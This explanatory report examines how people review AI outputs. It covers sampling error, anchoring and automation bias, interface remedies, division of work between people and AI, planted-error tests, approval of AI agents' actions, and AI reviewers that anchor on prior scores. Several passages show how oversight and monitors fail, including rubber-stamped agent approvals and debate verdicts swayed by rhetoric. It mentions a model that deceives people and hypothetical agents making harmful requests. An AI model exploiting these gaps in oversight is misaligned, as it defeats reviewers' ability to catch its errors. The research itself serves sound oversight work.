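Judging by resemblance also leaves out sample size. Tversky and Kahneman described a town with two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15. They asked 95 students which hospital had more days in a year when over 60% of the babies born were boys. Of the students, 53 said the two would be about the same, and the rest split evenly between the hospitals. The correct answer is the smaller hospital, because small samples stray further from 50%. *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?* gives about 98 such days for the smaller hospital and 48 for the larger, and reports that only 18 of 44 scientists answered correctly.

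Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that a result of 60% resembles the true 50% equally well whatever the sample size. *How do students reason about statistical sampling with computer simulations?* notes that people do correctly expect larger samples to give more accurate estimates. They seem to have more trouble working out how often a small sample will give a misleading result.

Suppose two teams use the same AI, which is wrong 5% of the time. One checks 20 outputs a week and the other checks 100. The first team will find an error rate of 10% or more in about one week out of four, while the second will do so in about one week out of 35. A manager who reacts to every bad week will mostly be reacting to chance results from the first team.

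People can also give more weight to the weaker of two samples. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, two thirds of the balls in an urn are one color and one third another. One person draws 4 red balls and 1 white, and a second person draws 12 red and 8 white. The second sample is stronger evidence that the urn is mostly red, giving odds of 16 to 1 compared with 8 to 1 for the first. But most people find the first more convincing because 80% of it is red.

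### A clean sample of 100 outputs

If an auditor checks 100 outputs and finds no errors, the system may be perfect, or it may be a fairly good one whose errors the sample missed. If a share *e* of all outputs is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains no errors is (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

| True error rate | Chance of a clean sample of 100 | Chance of a clean sample of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% |
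| 1% | 37% | 5% |
| 2% | 13% | 0.2% |
| 3% | 5% | 0.01% |

A system with a 1% error rate has a 37% chance of showing no errors in a 100-output check. At a 3% error rate, that chance falls to about 5%, so a clean sample is consistent with any rate up to about 3% at 95% confidence. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3 divided by the number of outputs checked. To lower the limit to 1%, the auditor needs about 300 outputs with no errors.

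The chance that the error rate is below 3% depends on both the check's result and the base rate of good systems, meaning how common they are, so it is not necessarily 95%. If half of the systems an organization audits have an error rate of 1% and the other half have a rate of 0.1%, a system that passes the 100-output check has a 71% chance of having the 0.1% rate.

The limit also assumes that the auditor recognizes every error. If the auditor misses 40% of them, a clean sample of 100 is consistent with an error rate of up to about 5%.

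### Random samples and rare severe failures

The calculation works only if every output had the same chance of being in the sample. Suppose a system handles 9,000 routine requests with an error rate of 0.5% and 1,000 difficult ones with an error rate of 20%, so about 2.5% of all its outputs are wrong. A random sample of 100 would contain no errors about 8% of the time. If the auditor took all 100 from the routine requests, perhaps because they are quicker to check, the sample would contain no errors 61% of the time.

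Alerts aren't a random sample either. In the example with 1,000 outputs, an auditor who looked only at flagged outputs would never find the two harmful ones that the detector missed. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this problem for the main US food-aid program. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to the target error rate. Adding ordinary review, which can also find errors in unflagged cases, raised that number to 25.

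Auditors sometimes have good reasons to choose cases deliberately, but the result then applies only to cases of that kind. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), researchers examined 25 apparent false alarms by AI judges, picked from particular categories to understand why the judges raised these flags. None was clearly a false alarm, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 12% for the share of false alarms among such cases. One case was unclear, and counting it as a false alarm would raise the limit to about 18%. The researchers say their audit does not estimate how common false alarms are.

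Even a random sample can easily miss rare, severe failures. Suppose one output in 10,000 gives dangerous medical advice. A random sample of 100 will miss this failure 99% of the time, yet a system that produces a million outputs a month will give such advice about 100 times in that month. To show at 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, an auditor would have to review about 30,000 randomly chosen outputs and find no cases. Auditors can find the failure much sooner by checking the requests most likely to cause it, but this won't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

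## Changing what reviewers see and when they see it

To reduce the number of errors reviewers let through, an organization can change the review screen, for example by delaying the AI's answer, adding a warning or showing the case against the answer. Researchers have tested many of these changes on people working with AI, mostly as remedies for anchoring and automation bias. Much less evidence supports remedies for availability, such as better checklists.

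### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers can't anchor on an answer they haven't seen, so the simplest remedy for anchoring is to hide the AI's answer until they have recorded their own.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven of them saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight recorded their own findings, then saw the AI's and could revise theirs. The AI gave a confidence score for every finding and put a red triangle next to those with a score of at least 60%.

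The final diagnoses matched the AI's flags on 91% of findings when radiologists saw them from the start and on 89% when they judged first. The difference looks small because most findings were plainly absent. It is clearer around the 60% line:

| AI's confidence in the finding | Reported by those who saw the AI first | Reported by those who judged first |
|---|---|---|
| 55–59%, no flag | 20% | 25% |
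| 60–65%, flag | 48% | 40% |

Findings just above and just below the threshold for flagging should be nearly as likely to be real, yet radiologists who saw the flags from the start reported more than twice as many of the flagged ones. Fogliato and colleagues estimate this gap at 24 percentage points. They also estimate a gap of 11 points among radiologists who judged the findings before seeing any flags and changed very little afterwards, so part of the gap has another cause. The flag itself probably accounts for about 13 points.

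The radiologists who judged first revised only 70 of their 10,560 judgments, or about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. Measured against the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists, the AI was right on 94% of findings and this group on 90%. The group's final answers still differed from the AI's on 11% of findings. These figures imply that the AI was right in about two thirds of those disagreements, so keeping the first answer was usually the wrong choice.

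The first judgment had apparently become an anchor itself. The same may happen in other studies where people give advice too little weight. Changing an answer also means admitting a mistake and reopening finished work. Fogliato and colleagues cite research in which people felt more regret after reversing a decision, even when the reversal improved the result.

This anchor seems to be stronger when people are confident. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports on 27 people who answered before seeing the AI's answer. In the 206 cases where the two answers differed, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale lowered the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42%. If people with a confidence of 3 switched half the time, those with a confidence of 5 would switch about a quarter of the time. The analysis controlled for whether the person and the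 AI were right, so the difference was not just due to confident people having better answers. But the analysis was exploratory and the sample was small.

Judging first offers little protection to reviewers who could not have answered the question themselves, because they give up their first answers easily. Gabriel Recchia and colleagues, in *Confirmation bias*, had 192 people answer difficult questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban before discussing them with a language model. Their first answers were right 55% of the time, hardly better than guessing. After the discussion, the probability they gave to the model's answer had risen from about 53% to 81%.

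The procedure took the radiologists no extra time on average, with both groups spending about 190 seconds per image, although individuals varied widely. But those who judged first rated the AI as less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Their lower ratings make sense because reviewers have already done the work by the time they see the AI's answer, which either repeats their conclusion or contradicts it.

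### Other ways to make people stop and think

Judging first is one form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick judgment at the moment of decision so that the person thinks it through. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three forms in an online experiment with 199 people. For each pictured meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

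Some participants answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. Others waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The comparison groups saw it immediately, with an explanation.

| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
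| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient, but that share was still much lower than among people without an AI. The three forms of forcing did not differ significantly, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer judging first to a 30-second wait.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex. People who trusted and liked a design more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so an organization that picks the screen its reviewers prefer may let more errors through. Forcing may also help some reviewers more than others. On the full task, which included the replacement, performance on the AI's errors rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy mental effort and from 3% to 6% among the others, though the second increase was not significant.

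### Warnings

A warning is easier to introduce than a new procedure. It is meant to make reviewers check an answer that they would otherwise accept or shift their own judgment toward.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings in three experiments with a total of 616 people. Participants classified pictures of invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more numerous. An AI recommended an answer for each of the first 60 samples. Its ten wrong answers were all on the same kind of sample, in which the colors were split 60 to 40. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI. The table shows how often they misclassified the kind of sample that the AI had got wrong.

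| Experiment and message | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no accuracy information | 29% | 19% |
| 1: "80% of the recommendations […] are correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: "20% of the recommendations […] are wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2: no warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 2: general warning that AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | about 14% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
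| 3: the same general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: the same warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

The first two experiments suggest that warnings help, but the third found no significant effect while the AI was on. The second and third used the same warning. If we simply pool their results, about 24% of warned participants' answers followed the AI's errors, compared with 32% of unwarned participants' answers. This kind of warning probably helps somewhat, but people who receive it still make far more errors than those working alone, whose error rate was 4%.

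Two of Vicente and Matute's more specific conclusions are less well supported than they appear. They recommend stating the error rate instead of the accuracy, but the groups given these two figures in the first experiment did not differ significantly. They also conclude from the third experiment that the warning protected people after the AI was off, because warned participants did not differ significantly from those who had never used it. However, the warned participants also did not differ significantly from the unwarned ones.

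Knowing how often the AI failed was not enough to stop people from following its errors. The uninformed participants in the first experiment did so more than anyone else, yet they later estimated its error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%. The warning may have worked by making people look harder at each sample rather than by correcting their beliefs about the AI.

Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, found that warning analysts about anchoring barely changed their agreement with a language model. Six analysts marked which of 13 topics appeared in school improvement plans. They reviewed some plans alone, some with the model's suggestions, and some with the suggestions and a notice that explained anchoring and asked them to be "extra critical". Their agreement with the model was 55% alone, 73% with suggestions, and 71%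 with suggestions and the notice.

The analysts also worked faster when warned, at 90 words a minute compared with 71. Akter and colleagues take this as a possible sign that the analysts relied on the suggestions despite the notice. But the analysts always did the plans with the notice last, so practice may explain the speed.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Akter and colleagues measured agreement with all suggestions, right or wrong, while Vicente and Matute counted only accepted errors. In Vicente and Matute's second experiment, the warning cut acceptance of wrong recommendations by about 13 percentage points, but only a sixth of the recommendations were wrong, so overall agreement with the AI would have fallen by only about 2 points. That is the same as the drop from 73% to 71% among the analysts. With so few analysts, we can't tell whether their drop reflects a useful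 effect or none.

The tasks and messages also differed. Someone told to watch for errors can resolve doubt about a tissue sample by looking at the colors again, but deciding whether a paragraph is about "instruction" or "curriculum" takes judgment. Vicente and Matute's warning was about the AI, so it gave people a reason to check its answers. The notice about anchoring described a flaw in the analysts' own thinking and didn't identify which suggestions were likely to be wrong.

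### Explanations and confidence scores

An explanation is meant to let reviewers check the AI's reasoning instead of judging whether the answer looks right. The explanation helps if it points to something reviewers can verify quickly. Otherwise, it may just make the answer look more like competent work.

Even an explanation that exposes an error may not help if nobody examines it. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the screen listed the ingredients the AI had recognized. Whenever the AI was wrong, the list lacked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, which was visible in the picture. People could have found the mistake by comparing the list with the picture, but when the AI's suggestion appeared immediately, only 8% of their answers in these cases were correct. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people treat the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence.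 Vicente and Matute describe the research on explanations as mixed, and note that the 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect of explanations on how well people and AI perform together.

A confidence score is meant to show reviewers how much weight the answer deserves. This works only if the score is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. If they are right only half the time, reviewers who believe the score will trust the AI too much. Fogliato and colleagues warned their radiologists that the AI's scores might not be probabilities in this sense.

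For a confidence score to help, reviewers also have to use it. Some of Buçinca and colleagues' participants saw the AI's confidence whenever the AI was unsure, but they did not do significantly better than those who saw only the explanation. In Rastogi and colleagues' experiment, seeing the AI's confidence described as "low" helped people catch more of its errors, but they were still much less accurate than people working alone.

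The display can also distort how reviewers read a score. The radiologists could see that one finding scored 59% and another 61%, but only the second had a red triangle. Showing the scores without the triangles would remove this artificial difference, but radiologists might then overlook more findings, because the triangles also helped them navigate a list of 33.

### Checklists

Checklists are the most direct remedy for availability because they list what to look for, so reviewers don't have to rely on the errors they happen to remember. According to Buçinca and colleagues, studies of medical diagnosis suggest that aids used at the moment of decision, such as checklists, improve accuracy more than teaching people about biases in advance.

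Recchia and colleagues tested something close to a checklist in their main study, in which 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on the same subjects as before. For each question, participants gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer, and then researched online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also received six AI-written questions to guide their research.

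The guidance did not help. Participants with it answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 74% for those without it, which was no better than accepting every answer from GPT-4. In the first wave of recruits, the guided group did slightly but significantly worse. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the guidance would help a non-expert find the right answer. The figure was still only 55% for items the model had marked as high priority.

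In one published example, the question was which of two Lojban sentences correctly translated an English one. The two differed in a single word. One item was for participants to look up that word, which could show which sentence was right. Another was to check a phrase that appeared in both sentences. This was useless for choosing between them, but finding that the phrase was correct could still make the AI's answer seem better supported.

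Something like this appears to have happened throughout the study. In both groups, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Several said they had found nothing to contradict it. A checklist item should therefore have an answer that would be different if the output were wrong.

An organization could choose its items from a log of past errors instead of from reviewers' memories or an AI's guesses. The log should come from a thoroughly checked random sample, not from the errors that ordinary review happens to catch. This idea rests on arithmetic and has no direct experimental support so far. In the earlier example, a sample of 600 reports contained 26 unit mistakes and 4 fabricated citations, and looking for one type raised the share caught from 20% to 90%. Suppose checking the units takes 30 seconds per report and checking the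 citations takes two minutes:

| Checklist item | Time for 600 reports | Extra errors caught | Time per extra error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 300 minutes | 18.2 | about 16 minutes |
| Citations | 1,200 minutes | 2.8 | about 430 minutes |

The citation check would be the better use of time only if a fabricated citation did at least 26 times as much harm as a wrong unit. The log would also need regular updates because a new version of the AI may make different errors.

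### Arguments for both answers

Reviewers can also ask themselves why the AI's answer might be wrong, a technique known as considering the opposite. It is meant to counter confirmation bias, and Recchia and colleagues cite research from 1984 that found it effective. It should also weaken anchoring if anchors work by bringing to mind evidence that supports them, although tests have given that explanation little support.

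In a study with 192 people, a language model supplied the opposing case. Each participant answered four questions, each with two options. After giving a first answer, half the participants read one argument for each option, and then everyone discussed the question with the model. When asked directly beforehand, the model had answered three of each participant's four questions correctly.

People who had read both arguments moved less toward the model's answer. In an exploratory analysis, they were also more often right when the model was wrong. Overall, they scored 73%, compared with 69% for those without the arguments, but the benefit was not significant. The model alone scored 75%. If the whole 4-point difference came from the quarter of questions the model got wrong, it would be about 16 points on those questions.

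The arguments also made people's stated probabilities less accurate. Those who had not read them were more confident in the model's answers, which were usually right.

Across both groups, participants gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model's replies during the conversation directly supported the right answer. In 40 others, participants noticed contradictions in the replies or pieced the answer together from several of them. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work with a model that was consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

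*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested removing the AI's recommendation. The 375 participants estimated the likelihood that each of four people earned more than the median income, based on 20 facts such as age and education. One group could click to see the evidence for and against a high income, but the AI did not say which was more likely. This group's estimates were no better than those of other groups, including people without AI, and its members took about 10 seconds longer per case than people who saw only a recommendation. Only 63% of them opened all the evidence in every round.

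Kornowicz contrasts this with an experiment on house prices by Le and colleagues, in which a similar design improved decisions without taking more time. They showed some of the evidence from the start, and participants judged 12 cases based on six facts, so participants had less to take in and more chance to get used to the display.

Having two AI systems debate each other has also produced mixed results. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 2026) found that rhetorical tactics such as jargon and extra length shifted people's verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. But *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) cites earlier work in which debates helped non-experts reach up to 88% accuracy on difficult reading questions.

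### Accepting fewer wrong answers and fewer right ones

A change that makes reviewers more skeptical can lead them to reject the AI's correct answers along with its wrong ones. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, the AI was wrong a quarter of the time. Cognitive forcing raised accuracy by 19 percentage points in those cases but raised overall accuracy by only one point, so accuracy when the AI was right must have fallen, from about 72% to 67%.

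Let *p* be the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, *g* the gain in accuracy on those cases and *l* the loss on the rest. The change improves overall accuracy only if *pg* is greater than (1 − *p*)*l*, which means that *p* must exceed

*l* ÷ (*g* + *l*)

| Change | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Accuracy when the AI was right | Improves accuracy if the AI is wrong in more than |
|---|---|---|---|
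| Judging first (dog X-rays) | 62% → 66% | 96% → 94% | 33% of cases |
| Cognitive forcing (meals) | 8% → 27% | about 72% → 67% | about 21% |
| General warning (second tissue experiment) | about 70% → 83% | about 99% in both groups | close to 0% |

The X-ray figures cover only findings on which radiologists seldom disagree, and the differences are small enough to be due to chance. If the differences are real, judging first would lower overall accuracy when the AI is wrong on 6% of findings. It could still be worthwhile if accepting one of the AI's errors did at least eight times as much harm as rejecting a correct answer. As AI systems improve, making reviewers generally more skeptical becomes harder to justify on accuracy alone.

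The loss can be avoided. The tissue warning caused almost none because people could easily see when the AI was right. Recchia and colleagues also found no loss on the model's correct answers when people read both arguments, although they cite an experiment by Kenton and colleagues in which AI judges did better on a model's wrong answers and worse on its right ones. The research guidance had the worst result because it made people move less toward GPT-4's correct answers but no less toward its wrong ones.

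A trial should therefore report both how often reviewers accept wrong answers and how often they reject correct ones. If it counted only the wrong answers they accepted, a screen that made reviewers reject everything would get the best possible score.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) examined court cases that a defendant had not contested, in which reviewers checked whether each case met the legal requirements for a judgment. Reviewers working alone did worse than the AI on every requirement. Those with the AI followed some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and they gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost from the wrong ones. A screen that made these reviewers distrust all of the AI's recommendations could easily have made their decisions worse.

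## Dividing the work between people and machines, and testing the reviewers

Even with a better screen, people have to review every output. An organization can instead let the AI decide some cases alone and have reviewers check the rest. To divide the cases well, the organization needs to know which ones people handle better than the AI and how many errors its reviewers catch.

Researchers have directly tested ways of dividing work between people and machines. The case for most ways of testing reviewers relies more on arithmetic and on practice in fields such as airport security than on direct tests.

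### Where people do better than the AI

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised August 2026) shows how to divide yes/no decisions between people and an AI. The method requires an AI that gives a calibrated probability, *x*, that the answer is yes. The accuracy of the AI alone is then *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. If *x* is 24%, for example, the AI answers no and is right 76% of the time.

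The researchers then measure V(*x*), the share of cases that people get right after seeing *x*. Wherever V(*x*) is lower than the AI's accuracy, the AI should decide alone. The designer doesn't need to know whether people's mistakes come from anchoring, distrust or lack of effort, because V(*x*) includes the effects of all three.

To estimate V(*x*), the researchers asked 1,501 US adults to judge 30 statements each as true or false. The statements came from a database built from Wikipedia, and about 65% were true. Participants saw a probability from GPT-4o, which had no internet access, and a link to a Google search. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and could win a further $20. The table shows estimated accuracy at four values of *x*:

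| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone | People who see the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when the AI gave a probability between 33% and 69%, and worse outside that range. Overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 73.5% for people and 73.3% for the AI, because people's advantage on uncertain cases offset their disadvantage on confident ones.

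V(*x*) also shows whether to give people the exact probability. Suppose half of the cases have a probability of 24% and half have 81%. People would be right about 76% of the time if they saw the exact figures, but only about 63% of the time if they saw the average of about 53% for every case. The estimated curve bends upward over its whole range, so hiding or blurring the probability never improves accuracy.

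### Five ways to divide fact-checking

Agarwal and colleagues used the curve to predict the results of five policies, then tested the policies on 2,000 new participants, who judged eight statements under each one.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without seeing its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
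| People decide everything and see one of three probabilities (low, middle or high) | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The best policy beat the AI alone by 1.6 percentage points and people with the AI's full help by 2.6 points. It worked because people didn't follow the AI enough when it was confident. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave even odds. When the AI was uncertain, they could look things up and add information it lacked.

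The first two policies did not differ significantly. Once the AI had handled the cases it was confident about, people learned little from its probabilities for the rest. In a setting like this, an organization could therefore remove any risk of anchoring by hiding the AI's answer for those cases, with almost no loss of accuracy.

Participants were reluctant to follow the AI mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. An earlier study, which shared two authors with this one, found that radiologists distrusted the AI but were not overconfident. An organization should therefore measure V(*x*) with its own reviewers instead of using a curve measured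 on the public.

### A better AI and costlier errors

The same curve can predict what happens when the AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's probabilities with those that GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, produced using web search.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
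| Best division of the work | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases sent to people under the best division | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With the newer model, having people decide every case would lower accuracy by more than three points, while sending them only the right 13.9% of cases would raise it by less than half a point.

Even that small gain is doubtful, because no one in the experiment worked with Sol, the newer model. The calculation assumes that people do as well on the cases that are hard for Sol as on those that were hard for GPT-4o. But a statement that a strong model can't settle with web search may also be hard for a person with a search engine. The database's labels add to the doubt, because when the researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors, they found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels.

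The method also requires the AI's confidence to be calibrated, and calibration can drift as the cases change. Once people stop seeing the confident cases, they will not notice that the AI has become overconfident, so a random sample of the automated cases should still go to a reviewer. The experiment covered only yes/no questions. The researchers say the approach extends to longer lists of possible answers, but tasks such as drafting a letter do not have a fixed list of answers.

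The experiment aimed to maximize accuracy, which counts every error equally. Suppose an AI rates 1,000 payments as 99% likely to be genuine, and 10 of them are fraudulent. If it approves them all, it makes 10 errors. A reviewer who catches 6 of the frauds but blocks 3% of the genuine payments makes about 34 errors, so automation is more accurate. But if a missed fraud does more than five times as much harm as a blocked payment, the review is worthwhile, before counting the reviewer's wages. A designer can use the method with different weights for different errors, but estimating V(*x*) for rare and severe errors would require far more data than this experiment collected.

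### Planted errors

An organization can test how many errors reviewers catch by mixing outputs it knows to be wrong into the ordinary queue and counting how many they find. Airport security uses a version of this called Threat Image Projection, which inserts images of fictional threats into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught each one. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, recommends it as a way to keep reviewers attentive.

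Planted errors also give an estimate of the errors that nobody found:

Total natural errors ≈ natural errors caught ÷ share of planted errors caught

If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, their detection rate is about 70%. If they also catch 35 natural errors, there were probably about 50 natural errors in all, and they missed about 15.

Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate. Catching 14 of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 46% to 88%, which would put the total between about 40 and 77 errors. With 140 of 200 caught, the range for the total would narrow to about 46 to 55.

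Planting more errors does not help if the planted errors are easier to find than natural ones. Suppose reviewers catch 82% of simple slips but 31% of conceptual errors, as Beck and colleagues' annotators did. If an organization planted only simple slips and its reviewers caught 35 natural errors, it would estimate that there had been about 43 and that reviewers had missed 8. If the natural errors were all conceptual, there would have been about 113, and reviewers would have missed 78. This mistake is likely because simple slips are the easiest errors to invent. It would be better to plant errors copied from a thoroughly checked random sample and estimate the detection rate for each type separately.

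Planting errors can also change the reviewer performance it is meant to measure. If 1% of outputs are wrong and the organization plants errors in another 2%, reviewers meet errors three times as often. Because of the low-prevalence effect, they may do better during the test than before or after it. Continuous testing avoids this problem because the planted errors become part of the normal work, and they may also keep reviewers alert.

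The test should include outputs known to be correct, so that it also measures overcorrection. The organization also has to remove any planted errors that reviewers miss before anyone relies on the outputs.

### Unaided second reviews

A second person can judge a random sample of the same cases without seeing the AI's answer or the first reviewer's decision. This finds errors the AI made, so nobody has to guess whether planted errors were realistic.

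EDPS describes two forms of the four-eyes principle. In the sequential form, the second person checks the first one's decision. In the parallel form, both judge separately. Suppose, for illustration, that each person catches 70% of errors. If they work separately and the second also catches 70% of the errors the first missed, they catch 91% between them. If seeing the first person's approval lowers that second figure to 30%, the total is 79%. The parallel form removes an obvious anchor, which is the first person's approval.

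Two separate reviews can also be used to estimate how many errors remain. Suppose one person finds 30 errors in a batch, the other finds 28, and 21 are on both lists. The second person found 21 of the first person's 30, or 70%. If the second person's 28 errors are also 70% of all the errors, there were about 40 in total. Together the two found 37, which leaves about 3. If the two tend to miss the same errors, more than that remain.

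Measuring reviewers' performance through second reviews takes a lot of work when errors are rare. If 2% of outputs are wrong and the first reviewer catches 70% of them, a second review of 500 outputs will find at most about three missed errors. Planted errors produce a usable figure much sooner. The two methods work well together because errors found in second reviews can serve as models for new planted errors.

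The EDPS warns that checking a sample after the decisions have taken effect may come too late for the people affected. It recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the AI's confidence is low. An auditor who does this has to give those cases less weight when estimating the overall error rate.

### Choosing reviewers and limiting their workload

An organization with enough data could choose reviewers by the share of errors they catch. A test with 20 planted errors may be too small, since a reviewer who catches 17 and another who catches 14 may be equally good. Skepticism about AI is not a sound basis for choosing reviewers, and neither is resistance to anchoring, which nobody can measure reliably.

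EDPS discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to rotate reviewers or limit their terms. He aims to keep them independent of the organizations whose systems they oversee, rather than to keep them fresh. Some evidence supports his concern. In experiments by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, participants followed discriminatory recommendations as readily as fair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. It is unknown whether rotation would have changed that. One drawback of rotation is that departing reviewers take with them what they have learned about where the system fails.

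The reason to limit how many outputs each person reviews is simpler. If a proper check takes two minutes, one person can make at most 240 in eight hours without a break. A manager who assigns that person 600 outputs a day allows 48 seconds for each, so most will not get a proper check.

Targets can make the problem worse. EDPS cites Robodebt, an Australian program that compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent out debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but managers set targets for how many went out, and many employees processed them without a proper review. Better training against bias would have done little there, because the employees were working to meet their targets.

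### Approving an agent's actions

AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands, editing files or sending messages, often ask a person for permission before they act. The approval rate is the simplest statistic about this kind of review, but it is a poor measure of whether reviewers are paying attention.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, and 50 of them are harmful. A perfect reviewer refuses those 50 and approves the other 95%. A reviewer who refuses one request in 20 at random also approves 95%, but lets through about 47 of the 50 harmful ones. If the agent were safer and only 5 of its 1,000 requests were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5%, only slightly less than the 100% approved by someone who accepted every request without reading it.

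The same ambiguity arises outside software. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS notes that this may reflect trust in the tool but raises doubts about how independent the officers' judgment was. To settle the question, the auditors would need to know how often officers followed the system when it was wrong.

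An approval rate becomes informative when combined with an independent estimate of how many requests should be refused. Suppose 80 of 1,000 requests are harmful and reviewers approve 950. They refused only 50, so they must have approved at least 30 of the harmful requests, and possibly all 80. A low approval rate doesn't show that reviewers are catching harmful requests either, since the requests they refuse could all be harmless.

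To measure the review directly, the system could occasionally ask permission for something plainly outside the task, such as deleting an unrelated folder, and block the action whatever the person answers. An organization could also reduce the number of requests by letting the agent take low-risk, reversible steps without asking. This follows the logic of the fact-checking experiment, though with agents, how harmful an error would be matters at least as much as how likely it is.

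### An AI as the second reviewer

A second human reviewer is expensive, so teams may want to use a model instead. Models don't get tired, and some review very well. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% for each paper's best human reviewer. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised points that no human had made.

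But criticisms from two different AI reviewers overlapped 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two humans. Part of the gap may come from the instructions, which limited each AI to five criticisms and so pushed them all toward the most obvious problems. Still, an AI probably adds more new points to a human's review than to another AI's.

Models can also anchor. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included a prior score, which the researchers had picked at random from scores below the passing mark of 4. Seven of the eight models then gave lower scores. The average fell by 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and by 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which also passed texts 22 percentage points less often. In a separate test on a company's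 data, a wrong earlier label overturned about 10% of correct judgments. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor an instruction to ignore the earlier score reduced the effect on scores.

Collins's objection to the human experiments also applies here. Nothing in the models' input indicated that the score was random, and a real earlier score would have been evidence. In the models that the researchers examined more closely, the size of the effect also depended little on how low the score was, whereas people move further in response to more extreme anchors. The models may have treated any failing score as a sign that something was wrong with the text. Whether they were anchored or used the score as evidence, the result is equally unwelcome for an organization that wants an independent second opinion.

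More recent models are susceptible too. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models a written policy, a borderline request such as a refund claim, and three very similar past cases. They then switched the recorded decisions on those cases from "deny" to "approve" and left everything else unchanged. Approvals rose by 54 percentage points for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and by 31 each for GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. In a separate run with DeepSeek, switching the decisions raised approvals by 43 points when the past cases were very similar to the request, but by only 9 when they were modeled on a different request.

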